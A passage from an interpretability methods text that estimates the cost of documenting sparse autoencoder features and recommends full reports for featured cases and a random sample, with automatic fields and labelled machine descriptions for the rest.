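As Paulo and colleagues note, people can't interpret every feature by hand when an SAE has millions. Suppose a long form takes four hours to complete, which is only a guess. Ten featured cases and 50 random features would then take 240 hours, or about six weeks of work for one person. A million features would take 4 million hours, or about 2,000 working years.

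Software can fill in the identity, corpus, number of tokens, seed, density, histogram, promoted tokens and sampled examples for every feature. The settings for *sae dashboard*, which produces Neuronpedia dashboards, already include the SAE's path, the dataset's path and the number of prompts. Copying these settings onto each page takes almost no work, so reports don't need to leave them out.

Automatic descriptions are also worth having for the whole dictionary because they make it searchable, but each needs a label such as "machine-written, untested". Scoring them all is harder to justify. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated prices, one detection draw for each of 34 million features would cost about $200,000, and a feature's score from one draw can be very unreliable. Five draws for each of 1,000 randomly chosen features would cost about $30 and give a good estimate of the average score.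 Scoring every feature makes sense mainly for small dictionaries, or when someone needs to find candidates for closer study.

More detailed simulation can cost far more. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues estimated that predicting the activations of 100,000 features on every token of one 4,096-token passage would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 if done naively.

Researchers should write the full report for every featured case and for a random sample of features from the whole dictionary, using the same fields for both. Readers can then compare the features the researchers chose with those drawn at random. A dead feature in the sample will have a short report, but replacing it with an active one would make the dictionary look better than it is.

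For rare features, even the automatic fields tell the reader little unless the corpus is large. A feature active on one token in a million would have about three active tokens in the text used for the GPT-2 page, and about 100 in the text used for the Gemma 3 page. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, requiring exactly ten activating examples cut the number of usable Apertus features by 51%. If a feature fails such a requirement, its page should give the reason, for example "not scored: 3 active tokens in 3.1 million".
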